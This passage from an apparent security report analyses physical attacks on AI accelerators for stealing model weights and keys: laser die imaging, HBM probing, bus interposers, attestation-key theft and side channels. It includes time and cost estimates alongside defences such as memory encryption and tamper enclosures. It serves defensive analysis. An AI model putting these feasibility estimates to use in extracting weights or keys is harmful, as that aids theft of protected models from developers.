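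Some newer chips will also be harder to inspect from the back. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) describes designs, arriving with the 2 nm generation, that move the power wiring to the back of the die, where the dense metal blocks infrared light and makes ion-beam editing harder. This will protect future accelerators but not Hopper or Blackwell, which have their power wiring on the front. Manufacturers also need other ways to find faults in the new designs, so they are adding test access points and circuits that reveal the chip's internal state. If they don't lock these features after testing, an attacker could use them to gain electrical access instead.

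Heat is a problem for every method that reads a running accelerator, because the cooler sits on the back of the die, which must be exposed to the microscope. An attacker could reduce the heat by slowing the chip's clock. Stopping the clock would eliminate the heat from switching and leave only the heat from leakage, so heat is less of an obstacle to imaging stored bits.

But freezing an accelerator would be difficult in other ways. The freezing method needs the voltage to drop suddenly, while an accelerator's power supply delivers a very large current and has many capacitors that keep the voltage steady. A frozen processor would also stop sending HBM the commands to refresh its cells. Unless the memory could refresh itself, its contents would fade during the scan, and the attacker would have to reload the model before the next scan.

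### Ten thousand snapshots

The H100's second-level cache, shared memory and registers together hold roughly 100 MB, which is the on-chip memory size assumed here. A 1 TB model would then require at least:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁸ bytes per snapshot = 10,000 snapshots

This assumes that every byte on the die is a weight and that no weight appears in two snapshots. If half the memory holds users' data, instructions and other working values, the attacker needs twice as many snapshots. The attacker would also have to stop the chip at the right moments. If each snapshot instead captured a random 100 MB of the model, collecting 99 percent of the weights would take about 46,000 snapshots.

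The time each snapshot takes is a greater obstacle. The next table uses published reading speeds to estimate how long it would take to read a key and a full model, generously assuming that the methods would work equally well on an accelerator's much smaller cells.

| Published reading speed | 256-bit key | One 100 MB snapshot | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 bits in 13 minutes (180 nm) | 24 seconds | 2.4 years | 24,000 years |
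| 288 bits in 2 minutes (20 nm, thermal) | 2 minutes | 11 years | 107,000 years |
| 384 bits in 65 minutes (60 nm) | 43 minutes | 257 years | 2.6 million years |
| 1 bit in 35 minutes (28 nm, frozen) | 6 days | 53,000 years | 530 million years |

The last column does not depend on the assumed memory size, because a die with more memory would need fewer but longer snapshots. To copy the model within 90 days, the attacker would have to read about 100,000 times faster than the fastest result in the table. Part of that gap is due to inefficient imaging, since the microcontroller image used about 22 pixels per bit. Needing only one pixel per bit would cut the 24,000 years to about 1,100. Using several microscopes on identical accelerators would reduce the time further, but finishing in 90 days would take thousands of them.

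An attacker might do better to read the weights as they arrive than to image them in storage. In the FPGA attack, Tajik and colleagues read data as it left the decryption circuit, and an accelerator's weights also pass through a decryption engine on their way to HBM. If the attacker could read one wire there by averaging 10,000 loads of the model, at 42 seconds per load, each wire would take about five days. AES produces 128 bits at a time, so if each bit has its own wire, reading all 128 in sequence would take about 20 months per accelerator.

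This estimate is far less than thousands of years, but it assumes ideal conditions. The attacker would have to find the right transistors among billions, separate their signals from those of neighbouring transistors and align 42-second recordings to within about a nanosecond. The engine may also divide the data among parallel circuits. Even so, the estimate is a reason to doubt that the snapshot calculation proves optical theft of weights is impossible.

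*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) says that most physical attacks on language-model systems have involved ordinary chips, and calls future attacks on systems made of several chiplets "equally realistic and concerning". The published optical results give little support to that view where the goal is to read bulk weights off the die.

The balance would be different for accelerators that store weights where they compute with them. *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) considers chips that represent each weight by the electrical conductance of a tiny component. In the proposed attack, an attacker moves a laser across the array and infers the weights from changes in the output currents. Because the weights stay in fixed places, the attacker could recover them gradually instead of catching them as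 they pass through a cache.

### Why a key suits these methods better

Gu and colleagues counted 32 copy-engine keys on the H100. Together the keys total 8,192 bits, the same amount of data as in the microcontroller image that took 13 minutes. With the right session key, an attacker could decrypt a whole recording of the PCIe link, so reading a few hundred bits from the die could reveal hundreds of gigabytes of the model.

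Keys are also likely to stay in place throughout the session, and designers have less reason to store them in the smallest possible cells. The attacker's main difficulty is finding them. At the 60 nm experiment's scanning speed of 3.3 milliseconds per pixel, one image of an 800 mm² die at 1 µm per pixel would take about a month. But every chip of the same model has the same layout, so the attacker could locate the keys on a practice GPU and then scan only a small area of the target.

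If a developer adopts Pattern Labs and Anthropic's proposal to send the model key only to the accelerator, the key will be on the die, which makes the die a more valuable target. The developer is still better off, because an attacker would need a failure-analysis laboratory and a method that works on a much more advanced chip, instead of a bus interposer that costs under $1,000.

The private key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU is another short, fixed secret, and someone who extracted it could use it to sign false attestation reports and request model keys. Skorobogatov and Vertal show that cutting the power does not protect a permanently stored secret, although their 130 nm memory chip was far easier to read than a modern GPU would be. Each GPU has its own key, so a developer who discovered the theft could reject reports from that GPU without replacing the others.

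## Memory encryption and tamper protection

Most attacks on HBM work only if the weights are in plaintext there, whether the attacker probes the wires, alters a base die, uses a test port or cools the memory. If an accelerator encrypted its memory with a key that never left the processor die, each of these attacks would yield only ciphertext. NVIDIA encrypts the memory of one accelerator, whose memory chips are outside the processor's package. For its accelerators with HBM, it has so far relied on the package and the building's physical security.

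### Encrypting at the speed of HBM

Encryption engines would sit on the processor die between the cache and each memory channel, encrypting every write and decrypting every read. A fully pipelined AES circuit, which starts a new 16-byte block every clock cycle, handles 16 GB per second at 1 GHz. A Blackwell channel carries 62.5 GB per second, so it would need about four of these circuits, and the whole package would need about 500. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as up to 22 TB per second, which would require about 1,400 circuits.

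*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) also describes running several AES engines in parallel to keep up with fast memory. The engines take up only a small share of an accelerator's die. If each AES pipeline needs 300,000 logic gates of four transistors each, 1,400 pipelines use about 1.7 billion transistors, or 0.5% of the 336 billion on a Rubin GPU.

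Suppliers already sell memory encryption engines. Synopsys' *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption* advertises one that supports HBM, handles more than 4 terabits (500 GB) per second and adds as little as four clock cycles of delay. Sixteen of them would cover the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell package. A GPU often waits hundreds of cycles for memory and runs other threads in the meantime, so four more cycles would matter little.

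Power may be a greater cost. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates it for an H100 by assuming that AES-GCM takes 75 operations per byte. The memory carries 3,000 GB per second, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second:

3 × 10¹² × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11 percent

The same calculation gives about 3 percent for NVLink. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated AES circuits would probably use less energy than general-purpose ones. *Technical Options* also raises the possibility of encrypting in software on existing GPUs, if someone can find a safe way to deliver the keys. The overhead would probably be much higher than 11 percent, because the H100 reaches its peak speed only when multiplying matrices, and AES consists mostly of other operations.

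### Counters and integrity checks

Synopsys' engine uses AES-XTS, the same deterministic encryption that leaks signing keys on the host memory bus. It would still hide weights well, because a block of weights has too many likely values for an attacker to compile into a dictionary. It would be less effective at protecting users' data and intermediate results, whose repetitions HyperTheft exploited.

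Counter mode removes the repetitions. *SeDA* (2025), a design for AI accelerators, uses a version based on the address a and a version number v, which increases with every write:

c = m ⊕ E(a, v)

Here m is the data, c is the ciphertext and E is encryption under the secret key. The engine can compute E(a, v) while the memory is still fetching the data, which hides most of the delay.

A version number must never repeat at the same address. If it does, the two ciphertexts reveal how the two pieces of data differ:

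c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An attacker who knows m₂, perhaps because it came from their own prompt, can then calculate m₁, which might be a block of weights. An attacker who can alter memory could try to force a repeat by restoring an old counter. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) explains that counter mode therefore needs integrity checks to keep data secret as well as correct.

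The usual check for tampering is a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum of the data, address and counter. A MAC exposes altered data, but not a replay, in which the attacker restores an old block with its old counter and MAC. To catch replays, the processor builds a tree of checksums over the counters and keeps the top of the tree on the die, where the attacker cannot change it.

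*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that Intel's TDX detects replays in host memory, but the DDRop attack, published a month later, made TDX processors accept old data as current.

The table assumes an 8-byte MAC for each block of data.

| Component | Extra memory traffic | Extra area | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES engines | None | About 500 pipelines for 8 TB per second | A few cycles |
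| Stored counters | One read whenever the cache lacks the counter | A cache for counters | Up to one memory access |
| MACs | 12.5% with 64-byte blocks; 0.2% with 4 KB blocks | Checksum circuits | A short calculation |
| Tree of checksums | Several reads when the cache lacks the upper levels | A cache for the tree | Up to several memory accesses |

These records also take up space. Yang and Jog note in *LÆGIS* (2026) that Intel's SGX reserves 25 percent of its protected memory for them. The same share of a Blackwell Ultra package's memory would be 72 GB.

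Protecting weights should add much less overhead than protecting general data, because the software writes them only once each time it loads the model. A single version number on the die could cover all of them, without stored counters or an integrity tree. The accelerator also reads weights in long runs, which suits larger MAC blocks. Only data that changes while the model runs would need the full set of checks.

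### How much encryption slows a GPU

Memory encryption cut a simulated GPU's matrix multiplication speed by 45 to 54 percent in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020). The GPU's six encryption engines had a combined throughput of 48 GB per second, much less than its memory could deliver. One of Synopsys' engines handles ten times that combined throughput, so the slowdown reflects engines that are too slow rather than encryption itself.

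Later designs aim to reduce the memory traffic from counters and MACs. *SeDA* reports that it reduced overhead by about 12 percent compared with other protection schemes, in simulations of both a server accelerator and a smaller edge accelerator.

Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would impose "prohibitive overhead", because a model needs fast access to its weights on every pass. NVIDIA's products cast doubt on this. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink at close to full speed. Each Rubin GPU has 3.6 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth, more than the H100's entire HBM bandwidth. Rubin's HBM still has six times the bandwidth of its NVLink, so encrypting it would be a substantial addition, but the available evidence suggests that the overhead would be high rather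 than prohibitive.

### Which accelerators encrypt their memory

NVIDIA (2025) states in its August 2025 release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. The entries for Hopper and the B200 contain no such statement. The difference fits the packaging explanation, because the RTX PRO 6000's GDDR7 memory is in separate chips connected to the GPU by wires on the circuit board. In the notes, NVIDIA does not specify the encryption mode or whether the card uses fresh counters or checks integrity.

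The card holds 96 GB, so a 1 TB model would need at least 11 cards. In that release, a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU, a limit that NVIDIA called temporary. Encrypted memory could therefore hold models of up to about 90 billion 8-bit weights, but not the largest models.

A direct measurement on this card would be the best evidence of how much memory encryption slows it. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) covers the RTX PRO 6000 and the B300, and attributes the slowdown in confidential mode to the path between CPU and GPU. This suggests that memory encryption is not the main bottleneck. But the result Phala highlights, matrix multiplication at 99.8 percent of normal speed, comes from the B300, which uses HBM.

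Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 introduced HBM encryption, but the study could not test it because no cloud provider then offered the chip in confidential mode. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, says HBM is unencrypted, and Jain and colleagues agree. Their account is more convincing because it is more recent and matches NVIDIA's release notes.

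| Accelerator | Memory | Public evidence of memory encryption |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR7 | Yes, in NVIDIA's release notes |
| NVIDIA Hopper | HBM | None from NVIDIA; independent accounts describe plaintext |
| NVIDIA B200 | HBM | None from NVIDIA; most independent accounts describe plaintext |
| NVIDIA Rubin | HBM4 | Unclear; NVIDIA describes memory as protected |
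| AMD Instinct, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | HBM | Not established |

NVIDIA's architecture article on Rubin mentions dedicated HBM controllers and confidential computing, but not HBM encryption. No widely known primary document states whether AMD's, Google's or Amazon's accelerators encrypt HBM. Until a manufacturer confirms that the memory cells hold ciphertext, a model developer should assume that they hold plaintext.

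### Designs that assume HBM is safe

Some researchers build on the assumption that nobody can read or alter HBM. One example is Yang and Jog's LÆGIS, which speeds up programs whose data does not all fit in the GPU's memory. When the GPU needs a missing page, the CPU has to encrypt and send it. In NVIDIA's current design, both sides work out the encryption counter from the order of transfers, so the CPU cannot encrypt a page until the GPU asks for it. The CPU then encrypts the page in software, at only 1.3 GB per second.

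LÆGIS keeps a counter for each page in HBM, which lets the CPU encrypt pages in advance. In simulations, programs ran 2.22 times as fast on average as in the existing confidential mode, and 2.74 times as fast when the GPU fetched more data ahead of time. The design relies on HBM to keep the counters intact, so it does not need a tree of checksums. If an attacker could alter the counters, the encryption between CPU and GPU might fail too.

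Yang and Jog trace this trust in HBM back to Graviton, an early GPU TEE design, and list many later papers that share it. They cite the sealed package and the lack of known Rowhammer attacks on server GPUs with HBM. These are reasonable grounds, but repeating the assumption in many papers does not test it.

*BOLT* (2025) also relies on having no exposed circuit-board wires, but notes that packaging cannot prevent every leak. Programs that share a processor can still learn about each other's memory accesses through its caches, and a GPU's TEE can leak information through the host CPU.

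### What encrypted HBM would leave readable

Memory encryption would leave weights in plaintext in cache, shared memory and registers, because the accelerator has to decrypt them before it multiplies them. A laser could in principle image them, though reading a large model at published speeds would take thousands of years. The chip's emissions would still depend on the weights, and also on the memory key. The encryption engines would use that key constantly, so they would need their own protection against power analysis. Masking a set of AES circuits is a smaller and better understood job than masking a whole accelerator.

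Encryption would not stop a program that gains access to another program's memory, because the engine decrypts whatever the GPU reads for that program. Its effect on Rowhammer attacks would depend on the encryption mode. With AES-XTS, one flipped bit of ciphertext scrambles a whole 16-byte block, which would make it hard to change a page table in a chosen way. In counter mode, the same flip changes exactly one bit of the decrypted data, so attacks like GPUBreach could still work unless an integrity check detected the change.

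The CPU would also remain a weak point, because an attack like DDRop could expose the model key and weights there without touching the accelerator.

### Enclosures that erase keys

Banks and certificate authorities keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, small computers built to resist physical attack. The strongest ones have a mesh of fine wires around the electronics. A battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh and erases the keys if someone cuts or drills through it. The highest of the four security levels in the US standard FIPS 140 requires a complete protective envelope of this kind.

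The best hardware security modules have a good record against physical attack. In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from IBM's 4758, which had the highest certification, but they did so by exploiting its banking software, without breaking through its protective envelope. Certification alone is weaker evidence of tamper resistance. In 2008, another Cambridge team tapped card data inside two certified payment terminals by passing a thin probe through gaps in their tamper protection.

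An enclosure around an accelerator could stop bus interposers, close-range antennas and attempts to open the package. It would work particularly well with encrypted HBM, because it would only have to erase a 32-byte key. With plaintext HBM, it would have to overwrite the memory or cut the power, which would work only if the contents faded before anyone could read them. Overwriting would take a Blackwell Ultra only about 36 milliseconds, but the processor would have to keep running. Mitard and colleagues' voltage attack on FPGAs defeated tamper sensors by stopping the clock that the erasing circuit needed.

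Heat makes a tamper-resistant enclosure for GPUs hard to build. A security module uses little power, while each GPU in NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra benchmark had a power limit of 1,100 watts. Coolant, power and network connections also have to pass through the enclosure wall without leaving a gap for a probe.

Data centres also need to repair their racks, and manufacturers are making them easier to open. NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* describes quick-disconnect liquid fittings and cable-free trays that take about 5 minutes to assemble, compared with more than 1.5 hours for Blackwell. Technicians have to take a compute tray offline to service it, but they can replace a network switch tray while the rack keeps running.

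A more practical design might seal each compute tray, which holds four GPUs, and leave the rack open. Technicians would swap a faulty tray without opening it and send it to a trusted repair centre. False alarms would be tolerable, because the developer could reload the weights from another copy. The accelerator's attestation would also have to report whether the enclosure was intact, because the service that releases model keys would have no other way to check. The developer would have to trust the enclosure's manufacturer and everyone authorised to open and reseal it.

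### Seals, cameras and inspection

Seals, cameras and inspections are cheaper. A seal may show that someone has opened a server, but it can't prevent them from doing so. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested a wide range of seals over many years and found that it could defeat them, often within minutes and with simple tools. A seal is therefore more useful when a camera also records the rack.

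Inspection works best against slow attacks. Recording a 1 TB model from HBM one channel at a time would take weeks even if each channel took only an hour, and the accelerators would be on a workbench throughout. Surprise inspections every few days would probably expose this, but they would be much less likely to catch the theft of an attestation key, which takes about 15 minutes with TEE.fail's method, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

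The essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. It argues that an attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on a live server and retrieve the data, which would involve several people who might leave traces or report the crime. This argument about deterrence is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks fail. The measures protect the developer from intruders and lone employees, but not from the company that hires the guards and controls the cameras. For protection from that company, the developer would need its own inspectors and video feed.

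### Checking where a machine is

The 2025 attacks exposed a gap in attestation, which showed what a machine was running but not who had physical control of it. Google, for example, publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. Anyone can run that firmware on an Intel server at home and get an attestation that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. The essay describes several ways to add the missing information:

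- **Cloud signatures.** Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro sign statements that a virtual machine is running on their infrastructure. When the essay appeared, Google offered no such signature for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines, though work on one was reportedly under way.
- **Platform Ownership Endorsement.** With this Intel scheme, an operator signs the identifier of each machine it controls. Resetting the machine changes the identifier and cancels the old signature. Intel has published the specification, but the tools had not shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent.
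- **Proof of Cloud.** Human witnesses confirm that a particular CPU is under a particular provider's control. The plan includes later stages with cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but only the witness stage was in use.

These checks address the simplest use of a stolen attestation key, in which an attacker buys a server, extracts its key and forges reports at home. The attack would fail because no trusted party has vouched for that server. But if someone extracts the key from an approved machine, even during one brief visit, the forged reports could pass until the operator resets the machine. A witness who inspects the machine also can't confirm that it stays in place afterwards.

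The main evidence for location checks is their adoption. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either added controls on who could join or already had them. This shows that operators took forged attestations seriously, but not how well the new checks would resist a determined attacker.

Most of these schemes identify the CPU. A developer also has to confirm that the GPU is in the same machine, because TEE.fail showed that an attacker can pass off a GPU report from another computer as their own. The developer must also trust the party that signs, which is the cloud company, the server's owner or the witnesses, depending on the scheme.

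### When the operator is the adversary

Intel and AMD rely on site security to prevent physical attacks. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, defending this position. Glaze calls the aim of removing the host from the trust boundary "a bad one" and argues that the technology's real value is in making it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. A large cloud company also has a strong reason not to steal, because one whistleblower could destroy its business.

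NVIDIA also appeals to practical difficulty. In the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a reply confirms that a physical attacker could read the unencrypted NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs, but suggests that suitable analysers would be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. TEE.fail recorded DDR5 traffic with cheap second-hand equipment, which is a reason not to rely on this difficulty.

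Critics reply that the operator may be the attacker, or may act under orders. The Ritual employee warns that governments can compel a provider to cooperate in secret, for example through US national security letters. These are a poor example for model weights because they can demand only limited records, such as subscriber details, but other legal orders could cover more. The employee also speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of the root keys in their chips. According to Nertney, NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of the GPUs' private keys during manufacture, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

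The critics' case is strongest when a model runs on a customer's premises. NVIDIA now publishes a reference design for running proprietary frontier models in "enterprise-controlled environments", and says that releasing the model key only after attestation protects the model from "the infrastructure, data owner and platform operator". The design gives real protection against software attacks by an administrator. But the customer also controls the building, the cameras and the repair schedule, so the argument for leaving physical attacks to site security no longer holds.

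A developer can reasonably rely on site security at a large cloud provider it already trusts. At the site of a customer it does not trust, encrypted accelerator memory and a sealed enclosure would protect the weights more directly, but neither is an established feature of the HBM accelerators that run the largest models. The developer can still keep its most valuable models at sites it controls.

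## What each attack costs

How much physical security a site needs depends partly on what a theft would cost the people who control the site. The published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. TEE.fail's "under $1,000" is the price of equipment, BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight is computing time, and nobody has published a budget for tapping HBM.

### One way to count the cost

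Every attack has up to five costs:

- D, the skilled labour needed to develop the method
- E, the equipment
- A, getting access to the machine
- H, the accelerators that the attack destroys or takes out of service
- uN, the cost of reading each unit (u) multiplied by the number of units (N), which may be keys, bytes or weights

The first theft costs

D + E + A + H + uN

and each later theft with the same method and tools costs only

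A + H + uN

For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues give only the value of E. If two specialists worked on the method for a year at an assumed $250,000 each, D would be $500,000, or 500 times the price of the equipment. Once the attacker has the equipment in place and controls the operating system, the labour for another theft costs very little. Schneier quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack", while the Ritual employee's essay gives about 15 minutes. Spread over ten thefts, the development cost would be $50,000 per theft.

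An attacker can also use one extracted key for several thefts. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* calls WireTap a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack. Each processor has its own attestation key, but someone checking a report cannot tell whether it was signed with a stolen one. The attacker can therefore keep using the key until somebody discovers that it was stolen and revokes it.

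New hardware can force attackers to pay D again. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes that accelerators last about three years, or that buyers upgrade every two, and argues that attackers would have to start again if each generation fixed the last one's weaknesses. New hardware would set back someone probing HBM, because the contacts and wiring change with each generation. It is less effective against bus interposers. WireTap's method worked again on DDR5 after the researchers built a new interposer, because Intel had kept deterministic encryption.

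### Prices for hardware, laboratories and labour

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in March 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. He gave this rough range before sales began, and large buyers negotiate their own prices. An operator who already hosts the model does not have to buy accelerators, but loses income while they are out of service.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that the ion-beam and electron-microscope equipment for reverse-engineering a chip in a laboratory costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. The estimate is for the paper's proposed chip, which has the model's weights built into its circuits. An accelerator made with a 5 nm-class process would probably need newer and more expensive tools.

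At those prices, renting is cheaper for short jobs. Buying equipment for $500,000 costs as much as renting it for 100 days at $5,000 a day, and buying it for $2 million costs as much as 200 days at $10,000 a day. But renting requires bringing a live accelerator that holds someone else's model into a laboratory whose staff might report it.

Labour is the least certain cost. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median wage of computer hardware engineers at about $155,000 a year in May 2024. Employers also pay for benefits and overheads, and few engineers have experience of attacking advanced chips, so $250,000 a year is a plausible round figure for employing one.

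| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One Blackwell accelerator | $30,000–$40,000 | Estimated by NVIDIA's chief executive |
| Eight accelerators, without the rest of the server | $240,000–$320,000 | Calculated |
| Complete eight-GPU server | No defensible figure | |
| Four accelerators out of service for 90 days | About $43,000 | Calculated, assuming $5 per accelerator-hour |
| Ion-beam and electron-microscope equipment | $500,000–$2 million | Estimated in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* |
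| Rented laboratory | $5,000–$10,000 a day | Estimated in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* |
| Laser-probing microscope | No defensible figure | |
| One specialist for a year | $250,000 | Calculated from the median wage, with assumed overheads |
| Access to a guarded data centre | No defensible figure | |

This report has no price for laser tools, but they belong in the same kind of failure-analysis laboratory as ion beams, so the laboratory's daily rent gives a rough estimate of the cost of using them. Tajik and colleagues needed fewer than ten working days for their optical attack on an FPGA. At $5,000 to $10,000 a day, the laboratory time would cost at most $50,000 to $100,000.

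These prices may fall. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* reports that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper, and that machine learning is improving side-channel analysis. It also says that smaller features and extra metal layers make it harder to find a particular circuit, which raises labour costs.

### How cost grows with the model

Stealing a model's key costs the same whether it protects a billion weights or a trillion, because the key is 256 bits long either way. The attacker still has to copy and decrypt the encrypted file, which takes longer for a larger model. At 1 GB per second, reading the file takes one second for a billion 8-bit weights and about 17 minutes for a trillion.

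The time an attack takes grows with the number of bytes for copying attacks and with the number of weights for correlation attacks. The next table compares a 1 GB model on one accelerator with a 1 TB model on four. The times are calculated from published speeds, except in the HBM row, which assumes one day to connect to and record each channel.

| Attack | What the cost grows with | One billion weights | One trillion weights |
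|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a key from host memory | Almost nothing | Minutes | Minutes |
| Recording unencrypted PCIe traffic | Bytes | 0.2 seconds | 42 seconds on each of four links |
| Dumping GPU memory at *GPUBreach*'s speed | Bytes | 6 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| Recording HBM channels | Accelerators | 128 days | 512 days |
| Imaging weights on the die by laser | Bytes | 24 years | 24,000 years |
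| Correlation analysis at BarraCUDA's speed | Weights | 11,000 GPU-years | 11 million GPU-years |

Model size matters little when each unit of data takes little effort to read. Recording PCIe traffic for the larger model means capturing a thousand times as much data, but the recording is still short. A recorder with 64 GB of storage would need at least four passes per link, or 16 in all. An operator could make them in an afternoon if reloading the model takes a few minutes.

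The cost of attacking HBM doesn't rise in proportion to model size, because memory controllers generally spread neighbouring addresses across channels. Even a 1 GB model probably has about 8 MB behind each of a Blackwell package's 128 channels, so the attacker would have to connect to all of them. The larger model has a thousand times as many weights but only four times as many channels. At one day per channel, reading all 512 would cost $2.6 million to $5.1 million at the rented laboratory's daily rate. At one hour per channel, working around the clock, the cost would fall to between $107,000 and $213,000. Neither range includes the cost of developing a working probe, which is probably larger and can't be defensibly estimated.

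At the same daily rates, laser imaging costs about 4 to 9 cents per byte, based on the fastest published result of 1,024 bytes in 13 minutes. Reading the billion-weight model would cost $44 million to $88 million, and the trillion-weight model $44 billion to $88 billion. A 32-byte key would cost less than $3 to read, but the attacker first has to find it. One full scan of a practice GPU takes about a month, which adds $150,000 to $300,000 in laboratory time. This assumes that the method works on a 5 nm-class chip, which nobody has shown.

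Correlation analysis takes six minutes of computing per weight at the speed Horvath and colleagues reported for BarraCUDA. At an assumed 10 cents per GPU-hour, the analysis costs 1 cent per weight, or $10 million for a billion weights and $10 billion for a trillion.

These amounts depend heavily on the attack's efficiency. Kraken's best example used 256 candidates and about 10,000 traces, compared with BarraCUDA's 35,000 candidates and up to 20 million traces. If every weight were that easy to recover, and computing time fell in proportion, recovering a trillion weights would cost about $37,000. However, that example relied on chosen inputs, which an attacker cannot supply to a language model. The true cost for a large language model could therefore be far below or far above $10 billion, and no single figure is defensible.

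The calculation is more useful for fine-tuning adapters, which contain few weights. At 1 cent per weight, recovering an adapter with 4.2 million weights would cost $42,000. Training one that size can cost much less, so the theft would make commercial sense mainly when the training data is private and valuable.

### Splitting a model over several accelerators

Large models have to run on several accelerators, which raises the cost of some attacks. A model split into four parts needs all four to work properly, so an attacker who copies only three gets less than three quarters of its value.

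The number of accelerators also multiplies the risk of damage. Suppose a package survives being opened and recorded with probability p. For each success, the attacker destroys (1 − p)/p packages on average, so for n packages the expected loss is

n × (1 − p)/p × price per accelerator

If an attacker needs four packages to survive and each costs $40,000, a survival rate of one half means destroying four accelerators and losing $160,000. At a rate of one in ten, the attacker destroys 36 and loses $1.44 million. Nobody has published a real survival rate for this work, but a state could afford even the larger loss.

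Splitting has different effects on the other attacks:

- Stealing the model key costs the same, because one key decrypts the whole file.
- An attacker who steals session keys instead needs a separate set for each accelerator, plus a recording of each PCIe link.
- A program that dumps GPU memory has to gain access on every GPU that holds part of the model.
- Correlation analysis needs traces from every accelerator. At BarraCUDA's 12 days each, one set of instruments would take 48 days to cover four, while the computing bill would stay the same because the number of weights does not change.

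### RAND's attacker classes

In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND sorted attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each budget is the upper limit for one operation. The last column is calculated.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | $1,000 |
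| OC2 | Professional hacker | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million | $100,000 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million | $100,000 |
| OC5 | Top state's highest priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | $1 million |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints these classes with the same budgets. They remain a reasonable starting point, but budget alone is not enough to classify an attack. TEE.fail's equipment fits within the amateur's $1,000 budget, but an amateur could not develop the method in a few days. The attack also requires control of the server, whereas RAND defines OC1, OC2 and external OC3 groups as starting with no access to the target organisation.

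A customer who hosts a model on its own premises does not fit any class well. It may have only an ordinary company's budget, but it has more physical access than most spies could get. For this attacker, A is close to zero, and most of the attack's cost is labour and equipment.

OC4's $100,000 per person would not cover the median wage of a US hardware engineer, let alone laboratory equipment. The budget makes more sense as what an agency with existing staff and facilities would spend on one operation. RAND stresses that a state's marginal cost for an attack is much lower than the full cost of developing the capability. A state with its own failure-analysis laboratory might spend nothing on E, so the $2 million price of an ion beam would not deter it.

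The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed particularly strongly about side-channel attacks. They also disagreed more about the abilities of OC4 and OC5 attackers than about those of weaker ones. Assigning a class to an unproven physical attack is therefore partly guesswork.

Work on tamper-proof AI hardware uses similar divisions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* calls a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if only some attackers can't afford to. An enclosure that stops a crime syndicate with a $1 million budget but not a state operation with $1 billion is tamper-resistant.

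*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three tiers of attacker. Commercial actors mostly attack software and firmware. Well-funded non-state groups can also buy the tools to extract keys by measuring power use or emissions. Only states with specialised laboratories can use ion-beam editing and probe inside the chip. Rental prices suggest that well-funded non-state groups may also be able to afford this third tier, because $100,000 buys at least ten days in a laboratory. The expertise needed to work with advanced chips is probably a better reason than cost to expect only states to succeed.

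Ansari also argues that such invasive attacks do not scale, because nobody could afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) relies on the same difficulty. It proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on every chip, so that an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to unlock each one. The main attacker it considers is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion. The difficulty of scaling these attacks is a good argument for controls meant to limit the use of large numbers of chips, but it protects weights much less, because a thief needs to succeed on only about four accelerators, and only once.

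For states, Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat, since one hidden change can spread through a whole production run. D is very large, but each repetition costs little. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study likewise rated this attack as much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it takes manufacturing relationships or a long-term presence.

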